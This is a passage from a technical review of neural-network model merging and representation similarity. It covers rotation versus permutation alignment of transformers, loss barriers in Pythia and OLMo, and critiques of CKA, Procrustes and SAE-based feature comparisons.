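Theus and colleagues tested these methods on vision transformers with six layers and 256 residual dimensions, trained from four seeds on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained two small GPT-2 models with six layers and 512 dimensions on books. Activation matching in the table is Verma and Elbayad's permutation method.

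| Method | CIFAR-10 barrier | CIFAR-100 barrier | GPT-2 barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, permutations only | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

### How much the rotation contributes

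The last two rows differ only in how the method aligns the stream, so they isolate the rotation's contribution. The rotation removed the rest of the barrier in the vision transformers and about three-quarters of it in GPT-2. The remaining barrier of 0.41 means perplexity at the worst point is about 50% higher than for the original models.

Part of this gap could come from training, which may have missed a better permutation. A rotation can change gradually, but a permutation changes only in jumps, which gradient descent handles poorly. Weight matching, which uses no data, allows a fairer comparison because it solves each step exactly for both kinds of map. On CIFAR-10, rotating the stream lowered the barrier steadily over the rounds, while permuting it hardly helped. This is good evidence that, in these small models, the residual streams share structure that a permutation misses.

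Theus and colleagues also found that the fitted rotation's eigenvalue angles, which measure how far it turns each of its separate planes, spread almost evenly around the circle. They take this as a sign that weight matching introduces largely arbitrary rotations. But a permutation that moves all 256 coordinates in a single cycle also has evenly spaced eigenvalue angles, so the barriers are better evidence that a permutation isn't enough.

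### Rotations inside attention heads

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, rotate the coordinates inside each attention head rather than the residual stream. They use one rotation for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs, and both have closed-form Procrustes solutions.

The gains were small for two vision transformers merged on CIFAR-10. Accuracy after plain averaging rose from 7.60% to 10.22%, about chance for ten classes. With the best of the four merging methods, it rose from 32.08% to 32.50%. Matching brought the two models' weights closer together, so a smaller distance between weights does not guarantee that averaging them will work.

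The reported gains were larger for some language models. For merged versions of DeBERTa trained to find names in text, the score on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 10.80 to 23.30. But those versions all came from the same pretrained model, so their residual coordinates already corresponded.

### Billion-parameter models

In June 2026, Li and Shen extended learned matching to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fit a rotation and an overall scale for the residual stream, along with invertible maps inside the attention heads. They keep the order of heads and neurons found by weight matching. They transform both models, although they prove that this adds no freedom over transforming one. Rotating A by G_A and B by G_B gives the same merged function as rotating only B by G_BG_Aᵀ. Transforming both still lowered the barrier for Pythia-1B from 0.28 to 0.23, presumably because it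 made the transformations easier to train. The reported barriers therefore depend partly on how well the transformations were trained and may not be the lowest possible.

The Pythia pairs in the table were trained on the same collection of text with and without duplicate documents.

| Models merged | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Trained transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
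| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | Not reported | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8B models trained on different datasets | 7.50 | Not reported | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Twin | 8.10 | Not reported | 1.53 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |

Training removed most of the barrier in every pair, but the remaining losses were noticeable. OLMo's perplexity rose from about 11 to 52 at the midpoint. The two vision transformers were 86% and 83% accurate, while their worst mixture was 69% accurate.

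Weight matching barely lowered the barrier for these large models, even though it includes a fitted rotation. The same kind of matching had removed most of the barrier in the small models that Theus and colleagues trained, without using any data. In the large models, nearly all the improvement comes from training on the loss. Li and Shen never replaced the rotation with a permutation while keeping the rest of the method, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement is due to the rotation. For Pythia-160M, removing the maps between values and outputs doubled the barrier to 0.37.

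They describe the paired models as independently trained but do not report the random seeds. If a pair started from the same initial weights, some of the correspondence between them could come from that shared start.

### Training on the merged loss

The transformations have many free parameters. For Pythia-1B, the stream rotation has about 2.1 million and the maps between values and outputs have another 8.4 million, together about 1% of the model's size. Changing these parameters doesn't affect what either original model computes, but it does affect what a mixture of the two computes. Training them can therefore cause the mixtures to learn things unrelated to correspondences between the models.

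The results show signs of this. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out articles from the same collection. The original Pythia-1B models had a perplexity of about 17.7. Before training, mixtures a tenth of the way from either model to the other were worse than the originals, at about 24. After training, they were better than both originals, at about 13, and the midpoint was at 22.3.

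Kiss and colleagues saw gains near the endpoints without any such training, but these averaged less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in image classifiers. The gain in Pythia is much larger, probably because the mixtures had adapted to Wikipedia text, which the original models could not do. The barrier compares adapted mixtures with unadapted originals, so it understates the damage from merging. The barrier is 0.23, but the loss at the midpoint is 0.54 higher than the loss of the best mixture on the path.

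Tests on other tasks support this reading. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Pythia-1B.

| Model | Everyday physics (PIQA) | Science exams (SciQ) | Easy science (ARC-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.95% | 83.90% | 56.73% |
| Plain average | 54.35% | 35.50% | 29.08% |
| Average after training both transformations | 56.42% | 64.40% | 37.16% |

PIQA questions have two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the merged model kept less than a third of the original's advantage over guessing. Li and Shen attribute the losses to a small training budget and no training on such tasks. They may be right, but a low barrier on Wikipedia text doesn't mean the merged model preserved most of what the originals could do. The improvement on SciQ shows, though, that the training did more than adapt the model to Wikipedia's style.

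### Low barriers without shared features

Even a merged model that works well on every task need not come from matched features. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, deliberately choose permutations that keep two networks from interfering with each other. Let a_A and a_B be the networks' activations in a hidden layer, and let W_A and W_B be the next layer's weights. They look for the permutation P that minimizes

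‖W_APa_B‖² + ‖W_BPᵀa_A‖²

on average over the inputs. If both terms are zero, each network's weights ignore the other's activations, so the two computations run side by side in the merged network. This is the ensemble effect that Ito and colleagues had earlier found in very wide networks, but the permutation makes it possible at smaller widths.

For VGG-11 at its standard width on CIFAR-10, the original networks averaged 86.7% accuracy. Plain averaging gave 60.9%, permuting to make the weights similar gave 80.4%, and permuting to avoid interference gave 87.1%. This last method also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. Here the researchers added the weights instead of averaging them, and the merged network's outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to those of an ensemble. The two networks probably share few features beyond simple strokes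 and edges.

The experiments cover only MLPs and convolutional networks, so nobody knows whether merged transformers work this way. A rotation would make it easier to keep the two models' features apart, though. If each model uses less than half of the stream's dimensions, a rotation can turn B's activations into directions that A leaves unused. A permutation can do this only if the unused directions lie along the axes. So when a rotation lowers a barrier more than a permutation does, the reason may be that it aligns shared features or that it keeps different features apart more effectively.

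Shared structure is the more likely explanation for the small transformers. Weight matching makes the two models' weights as similar as it can, which favours overlap, and it removed most of the barrier. Learned matching then changed the rotation only moderately, turning most planes by less than 45 degrees. This argument is much weaker for the billion-parameter models, because weight matching hardly lowered their barrier.

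Comparing the aligned activations would test more directly whether two models share features or only avoid interfering with each other. If they share features, their rotated residual streams should be similar when they process the same input. If they only avoid interference, the streams should be nearly orthogonal. Theus and colleagues report the loss along the path between the models, as do Li and Shen, but neither group reports this similarity.

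### Controls for a fitted path

Some existing experiments limit how much the fitting alone could explain. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from weight matching, the barrier disappeared after one or two passes through the data, but without weight matching a barrier remained after 15. This suggests that training on the loss does not easily create a path from every starting point, although a poor start could also trap training before it reaches a good solution that exists.

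They also tried training only at the exact midpoint. The loss was low there but significantly higher on both sides, as one would expect if the fit had improved a single mixture without aligning the models. Researchers should therefore measure the loss along the whole path, not only at the point used for training.

Another variant used "soft" permutations, which can blend several neurons into one. These often improved the midpoint further, but the transformed model no longer computed exactly the same function, so a better midpoint can come from changing a model rather than aligning it.

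A control with an unrelated partner would show how much the fitting can achieve without shared features. Kiss and colleagues built such a partner for image classifiers by reflecting each weight of the second network, with probability one half, about the corresponding weight of the first. This keeps every weight the same distance from the first network's, but the result is no longer a trained network. Moving the first network a tenth of the way towards the real, permuted partner raised accuracy, while moving it a tenth of the way towards the scrambled one lowered accuracy by about 0.08 percentage points. For transformers, one could train the transformations in the same way on a real partner and a scrambled one, then compare the barriers. If the scrambled partner also gave a low barrier, a low barrier with the real partner would not be evidence of shared features.

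A third network can test whether the alignments reflect coordinates that all runs share. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* describes a test that aligns networks A and B separately to a reference network C, then measures the barrier between A and B. A fit that exploits quirks of one pair should fail this test, because A and B are never aligned directly to each other. In the networks tested, the barrier was much higher than when A and B were aligned directly, though it fell as the networks widened. The imperfect matching algorithm may explain part of the difference.

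This control matters most for transformations trained on the loss. According to Theus and colleagues, earlier work on permutations argued that weight matching carries over between pairs of networks better than training on the loss, because training may overfit to the loss around a particular pair. Their transformer experiments align only two models at a time, and they leave merging three or more to future work.

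## What high CKA or Procrustes similarity shows about shared features

Permutation matching gives a low score to two networks whose activations differ only by a rotation. Researchers often avoid this problem by using measures whose scores don't change when either network's activations are rotated, mainly centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes similarity and linear regression. These measures reliably recognize rotated copies, but for other pairs of networks, a high score can come from a small part of what the networks represent, and superposition can give a low score to networks with identical features.

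### Three measures that allow for rotation

Put the two networks' activations on the same inputs into matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Let ‖·‖² be the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced linear CKA as a measure for neural networks:

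CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA's numerator, ‖XᵀY‖², is the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs as represented in the first network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. Multiplying these two matrices entry by entry and summing the results also gives ‖XᵀY‖². CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two matrices that describe how each network relates the inputs to one another.

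The Procrustes alignment used earlier for merging weights also works on activations. If we first scale both matrices so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the distance to minimize over orthogonal matrices Q is, when squared,

‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2tr(QᵀYᵀX).

Let YᵀX = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. The trace is then the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when that matrix is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ, as before. The Procrustes similarity is this largest sum, σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and the Procrustes distance is the square root of 2 minus twice the similarity. The matching distance of Khosla and Williams allows only permutations, so it is never smaller than the Procrustes distance.

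Linear regression predicts each neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y. Its score is the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices B. Since B can stretch directions as well as rotate them, regression allows more than the other two measures. Its score also depends on which network predicts the other.

| Change to one network's activations | One-to-one matching | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Linear regression |
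|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all neurons by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotate the axes | Changes the score | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply each neuron by its own positive number | No effect | Changes the score | Changes the score | No effect if this network is the predictor |
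| Apply any other invertible linear map | Changes the score | Changes the score | Changes the score | No effect if this network is the predictor |

For example, suppose network A has four neurons, and each of eight inputs sets one neuron to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0. Network B multiplies A's activations by the orthogonal matrix

½ [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]].

Within each network, every neuron's column has a squared length of 2 and is at right angles to the others, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both 4. All 16 dot products between A's neurons and B's are 1 or −1, so CKA is 16/(4 × 4) = 1. The Procrustes similarity and R² are also 1. But every neuron in A correlates at 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in B, so no matching can score above 0.5.

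A CKA of exactly 1 means that every direction in one network has a counterpart in the other with the same activations on these inputs, up to an overall scale. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA scores very close to 1 imply high Procrustes and regression scores. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between two networks limits how much their linear decoders can differ on average.

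If all features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and lie at right angles, all three scores equal the fraction of features the networks share. Two networks with 100 features each and 60 in common would score 0.6, even if their axes differ. Superposition lowers the scores below this fraction, while unequal variances and small samples can raise them far above it.

### How superposition lowers the score

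Liu and colleagues analyze what happens when feature directions overlap. They write a network's activations as y = Az, where z holds the values of n features. The matrix A, which is the transpose of the mixing matrices used earlier, has one row for each of m neurons. Column k of A is the direction of feature k, so the Gram matrix G = AᵀA contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions.

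For two inputs with feature values z₁ and z₂, the dot product of their activations is z₁ᵀGz₂. If the columns of Z hold the feature values of all the inputs, the numerator of CKA is

tr(ZᵀG_aZ ZᵀG_bZ) = tr(ZZᵀG_a ZZᵀG_b).

With whitened features and many inputs, ZZᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity. The feature values then cancel, leaving

CKA ≈ tr(G_aG_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²)),

which is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices. A rotation Q has no effect because (QA)ᵀQA = AᵀA. But CKA does depend on which features overlap and by how much.

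In the earlier example, two networks with three neurons each combine the same six features in different pairs. Each network's Gram matrix has ½ in its six diagonal entries and in the six off-diagonal entries for that network's pairs, so its squared entries add up to 12 × ¼ = 3. Only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both matrices, and their products add up to 6 × ¼ = 1.5. CKA is therefore 1.5/3 = 0.5, the same as the matching score.

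More compression lowers the score further. If the entries of both mixing matrices are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the numerator averages m²n and tr(G²) averages mn(m + n + 1), so CKA is about m/(m + n + 1). When m is much smaller than n, this is roughly m/n. For 100 neurons and 1,000 features, CKA is about 100/1,101, or 0.09.

If only 16 features are active at a time, a good decoder could probably recover all the features from either network, even though a CKA score this low would normally suggest that the networks have little in common. The rough threshold for exact recovery is 16 ln(1000/16), or about 66 neurons, and each network has 100. Regression scores hardly better than CKA, with an R² of about 0.10, because 100 neurons cover only a tenth of the 1,000 dimensions in which the features vary. By a similar estimate, the Procrustes similarity is about a quarter.

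Liu and colleagues confirmed the CKA and regression predictions in simulations with 1,000 features. They note that independent random mixing is a worst case. Two networks trained on the same data may well give related features similar directions, which would make the networks' Gram matrices more alike.

### Fewer shared features, higher score

Superposition can even reverse a similarity ranking, so that the network sharing fewer features gets the higher score. Suppose three networks each represent 1,000 features, with 50 active at a time, so that recovering the features takes about 150 neurons. Networks A and C have 450 neurons, and network B has 150. B shares all of A's features, while C shares only 700.

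For networks with l features each and a shared fraction u, the calculation above becomes

CKA ≈ u √(m_a m_b / ((m_a + l + 1)(m_b + l + 1))).

This gives 0.20 for A and B, and 0.22 for A and C. Compression lowers B's score more than the 300 missing features lower C's, so anyone using CKA to find the network most like A would wrongly choose C. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where networks shared between 70% and 100% of their features.

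### Comparing recovered features

Comparing features instead of activations should avoid this problem if the features can be recovered. Liu and colleagues first tested this with linear maps trained to compress 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time, and encoders trained to recover them. As the number of neurons fell, one network's raw activations became worse at predicting the other's. Predictions from the recovered features stayed almost perfect until there were too few neurons to recover the features.

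These encoders were trained using the true features, which nobody has for a real network. SAEs trained only on the activations did somewhat worse, but still much better than the raw activations. The researchers helped the SAEs by setting both the number of dictionary features and the number active at a time to the true values.

For real networks, Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP image encoders on ImageNet images. In most comparisons, one network's SAE features predicted the other's activations at least as well as its raw activations did. Superposition would produce this result, but the evidence is weak. The SAEs were trained jointly to reconstruct each network's activations from both its own and the other's, so their training included the same prediction that the test measured. Testing on new images rules out memorization but not this advantage. The SAEs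 also had a nonlinear encoder and twice as many entries as the layers had neurons, so they could have picked up nonlinear relationships unrelated to superposition. The SAEs of Longon and colleagues, which also generally predicted better than neurons, are better evidence because they were trained separately.

### High scores from a few strong directions

Two networks can also score highly with almost no features in common. Suppose each represents 100 uncorrelated features on separate neurons, but they share only one. If the shared feature has a standard deviation of 10 and all the others have 1, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. Procrustes similarity and R² are both 100/199, or 0.50. One-to-one matching gives an average correlation of 0.01, which here equals the fraction of shared features.

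CKA is the most affected because it sums squared singular values, while Procrustes similarity sums the singular values themselves. A feature with 100 times the variance of another therefore counts 10,000 times as much in CKA. Transformers have such high-variance directions, including the outlier coordinates described earlier.

One unusual input can have the same effect. If, in both networks, one token in a sample of 1,000 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, CKA exceeds 0.99 even when the networks' responses to the other 999 tokens are unrelated. This is another reason to leave out the first token of a text, as de Varda and colleagues did.

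Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much CKA can miss in BERT. They deleted the last layer's principal components (uncorrelated directions sorted by variance), starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA difference exceeded that between two training runs. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier reading sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its own difference between training runs after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%.

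High-variance directions can also make CKA and Procrustes similarity low when networks share features. Suppose two networks have the same 100 uncorrelated features on the same neurons. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, except for one that has a standard deviation of 100 in the second network. Every neuron has a perfect match and R² is 1, but CKA is only 0.10 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* also constructs pairs that have perfect regression scores but whose CKA tends to zero.

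### Too few inputs

Small samples inflate the scores of unrelated networks. Regression is especially vulnerable because a network with as many independent neurons as there are inputs can fit any target exactly, so R² is 1 whatever the two networks represent. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to every network of this kind. Researchers can detect this in regression by testing the fitted map on new inputs.

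CKA has a milder form of the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that its chance level grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For activations that are pure Gaussian noise, with d neurons in each network and s inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(d + s). Two unrelated networks with 4,096 neurons each would score 0.80 on 1,024 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions than there are neurons, so their chance level is usually lower, but it can still rise with width.

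Corrected versions of CKA subtract the similarity expected by chance. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses a corrected version that can be negative, and does not claim that the final ratio is exactly unbiased. Another way to account for chance similarity, which works for any measure, is to shuffle the inputs in one network so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, then recompute the score.

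### Similar scores for different networks

A high score can also come from the inputs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained to memorize random labels and with an untrained network. CKA between their early layers was high, although their filters looked very different, probably because even a random layer roughly preserves which images resemble one another. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal this, because all three networks process the same images. Comparisons therefore also need a pair of untrained networks as a baseline, as permutation matching does.

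Two classifiers can have similar last layers because they separate the same classes, even if they use different features to do so. Suppose one recognizes ten classes of object by shape and another recognizes them by colour. If both are accurate, the last layer of each may group images into ten tight clusters, one for each class, and the CKA between those layers could be close to 1.

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised CKA between all its layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. In the network with raised scores, training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far from the rest. The experiment shows that CKA can change greatly while a network's behavior hardly changes. However, the changes were deliberate and the scores compared layers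 within one network, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading scores between two networks.

No measure in later tests has avoided all these problems. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the ReSi benchmark compared more than 20 similarity measures against differences in networks' accuracy and predictions, and none was consistently best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination works. It found CKA values harder to interpret than stitching results, and a variant of CKA sometimes deviated substantially from those results.

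Procrustes distance did well on most of the tests by Ding and colleagues, so it is a reasonable default when a layer has a few very strong directions. But none of the measures they tested predicted well how separately trained BERT models would differ on unusual test questions, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.24.

### Whether capable models converge on one representation

These problems affect the best-known claim about shared representations, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they showed that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability. Their claim covers models that differ in architecture, data and objective, not just in random seed.

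Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. The original method compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the highest score. Larger models tend to be wider, which raises the CKA expected by chance, and deeper, which gives more layer pairs to pick the highest score from.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recorded the highest score each time. They set the zero point at a level that only about 5% of these scores exceed. For example, if that level is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

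After this correction, the correlation with the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. But it stayed at about 0.85 for a third measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. This measure's chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

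You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after correction, and it correlated at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour measure across the 204 pairs.

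That correlation is partly expected, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. The tree overlap is therefore partly another measure of local agreement, and is weak evidence that models also agree on global structure.

You et al. make a stronger case that exact distances matter. They gave each shared link less credit the more its relative length differed between the two models. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of the credit, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but the rise with model size also became weaker.

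Superposition is one possible explanation for these results. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may score higher because they compress their features less, even if they share no more features. They also suggest that linear compression distorts global geometry more than local neighbourhoods. Randomly mixing features into 100 neurons typically changes the distance between two inputs by about 7%. If an input's neighbours are clearly closer than all other inputs, they stay its neighbours in both networks even though the distances differ. Nobody has tested whether this explains the pattern in real vision and language models.

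Two models can also agree on which inputs are neighbours while using different features. Both may place beach photographs and their captions close together, one because it detects sand and water and the other because it recognizes words about holidays. The corrected results are good evidence that more capable models increasingly group the same inputs together, but they do not identify any feature the models share.

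## Carrying features between networks with a fitted rotation

The rotation fitted to compute a Procrustes similarity score can also carry a direction from one network into another, where researchers can test whether the direction still works. The direction may be a dictionary feature, a probe (which detects whether a concept is present in the activations) or a steering vector (which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behavior).

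### One run's dictionary on another run's activations

In the most direct test, McCann (2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two kinds of transformer, then applied the SAE from one training run to the activations of another. The smaller model has two layers, 64 residual dimensions and 104,448 parameters. Its task, Dyck-3, is to read strings of three kinds of bracket and output at every position the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has been valid so far. In the main set of five runs, four reused the first run's trained input and output weights. The larger model is Pythia-70m, which has 512 residual dimensions and nine public runs with different seeds.

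Explained variance is the R² of an SAE's reconstruction of activations, so it is negative when the reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean. For each pair of runs, McCann measured explained variance, fitted a Procrustes rotation to the activations that both runs produced on the same inputs, and measured it again on the rotated activations. McCann also recorded how strongly each dictionary feature's activation on one run correlated with its activation on the other. The ranges in the table cover different points along the residual stream.

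| Measurement | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, unrotated | Negative at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, rotated | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature correlation, unrotated | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Feature correlation, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The unrotated Pythia scores were negative from the middle of the network onward. Five more bracket models with no shared weights gave similar results. Their explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 after. McCann concludes that separate runs learn the same features and that a random rotation hides the correspondence.

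### What explained variance leaves out

McCann also ran the bracket model's SAE on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of their variance, nearly as much as for another run's rotated activations. The random vectors were not a network's responses to inputs, so a score this high is not evidence of shared features.

The noise scores well because the dictionary has eight times as many directions as the stream has dimensions, so it can reconstruct almost any vectors that vary mainly along the same directions as the SAE's training data. Suppose run A's activations vary mostly along (1, 0) and run B's mostly along (0, 1). Training barely penalizes A's SAE for errors in the second coordinate, so it fails on B's activations. Rotating B's activations by 90 degrees fixes this, even if the two runs respond to entirely different properties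 of the input. A Procrustes fit tends to align high-variance directions even for unrelated activations, because those directions dominate the dot products it maximizes.

The score also compares the SAE's output only with the rotated activations it received, not with the first run's activations on the same token. Part of the gain may come from correcting the mean rather than from rotating, because McCann subtracted each run's mean before fitting the rotation. Shuffling one run's tokens before fitting the rotation would be a useful control. If explained variance still recovered, the recovery would have nothing to do with features.

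The feature correlations are better evidence because they compare the runs token by token. On Pythia, the share of dictionary features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% before rotation to between 15% and 51% after it. Lining up variances alone would not produce this rise, so the runs share structure that can't be seen by comparing their unrotated axes. But even at the best point in the network, about half of the features stayed below 0.5.

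Explained variance can be high while feature correlations are low, because a large dictionary can rebuild similar vectors from different entries. Suppose two dictionary directions are 20 degrees apart, and on some token run A's activation lies along one while run B's rotated activation lies along the other. The SAE rebuilds both vectors well, but a different feature fires for each run. Small errors in the rotation can therefore lower the correlations considerably, so the correlations may underestimate how similar the models are.

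The directions in these dictionaries also may not correspond to anything the model uses, because they were learned from very little text. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 16 tokens for each of the 4,096 directions. Bricken and colleagues, by comparison, used 8 billion activation vectors.

A rotation did not make the runs' weights match either. For the bracket model, McCann searched over rotations of the stream together with reorderings of heads and neurons. In the worst-matched weight matrix, the average squared difference between entries was still 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001. The damage from removing each of ten components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs. Different weights can produce the same activations, so these results don't rule out shared features, but they suggest that the runs divide the work differently among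 their components.

### How random the rotation is

McCann goes further and argues that the rotation between two runs is a uniformly random one. One argument uses the distance between the fitted matrix R and the identity matrix I, whose square is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is typically about 1 in size, so with d = 512 the distance is very close to √1024 = 32. The fitted rotations for Pythia averaged 31.99.

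A random permutation would pass this test too. On average it leaves one coordinate in place, which puts a single 1 on its diagonal, so the distance is about √1022, or 31.97. With random signs, the diagonal sums to zero on average and the distance is 32.00. The test shows only that coordinates do not keep their index from one run to the next, as expected after separate random initializations.

McCann next argues from R's eigenvalues, which lie on the unit circle. For a random rotation, their angles are spread almost evenly. McCann pooled 28,672 angles and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare them with angles from simulated random rotations. The gap was 0.0027, with a p-value of 1.000.

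The test would typically not reject a random permutation. As noted earlier, each cycle of coordinates has evenly spaced eigenvalues, including one at angle zero. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, so about seven eigenvalues are at zero and the rest are spread around the circle. That produces a gap of roughly 0.01, but with samples of this size, the test rejects at the 5% level only when the gap exceeds about 0.02. A plot of the angles would still show the small spike at zero.

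The distance to the nearest permutation does separate the two cases. It would be 0 if R were a permutation and about 22.6 if R were a permutation with random signs. McCann measured 29.6. By the same formula as before, the entries of R picked out by the best permutation therefore average 0.144, within the 0.14 to 0.16 range estimated earlier for a random rotation. So most residual coordinates in one Pythia-70m run have no single counterpart in another.

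This result is compatible with the weak axis preference that de Varda and colleagues found, because random axes kept 92% of the native matching score in their data. A preference that small would be hard to detect here. If the matched entries of R were 0.02 larger on average, the distance would fall only from 29.6 to about 29.25, which is about as much as the uncertainty in the estimate for a random rotation. But if Adam had placed most features on single axes in both runs, R would look much more like a signed permutation than it does.

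Part of R may look random only because of sampling noise. Procrustes fits a rotation across all 512 dimensions, and noise largely determines the result in any dimensions where the activations barely vary or don't match between the two runs.

McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia-70m run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At one middle layer, the fitted rotation was a distance of 16.8 from the identity. This is equivalent to an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so the two checkpoints' axes still mostly corresponded. Yet without the rotation, one checkpoint's SAE had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other's activations, compared with 0.73 with it. A strongly negative score is therefore weak evidence that two models' axes are unrelated.

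### Decoder directions that match too well

Another of McCann's measurements conflicts with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run's unrotated activations and compared each decoder direction in one run with the closest direction in another. At the intermediate layers of Pythia, the average cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. But if a random rotation separates the runs, a feature's direction in one run should be unrelated to its direction in the other. The closest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about

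√(2 ln 4096 / 512) = 0.18.

McCann's explanation, that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes, can't be right if both SAEs work on their own runs. A decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's axes, so rotating the activations also rotates the decoder's directions.

A likelier cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights. With so little training text, many directions may have moved only slightly, and a dictionary entry that never fires receives no gradient, so it does not move. The cosines are also suspiciously high compared with results from SAEs trained on one model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the SAE's own seed left just 30% of features shared.

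McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialized, so this is a conjecture. If it is correct, the high cosines mainly measure how little the SAEs learned. One could test it by retraining the SAEs from different starting weights and comparing their decoders before and after applying R. If the cosines were near 0.18 before the rotation and rose sharply after it, that would be much stronger evidence of shared features than any explained-variance result.

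### Rotating words into another model

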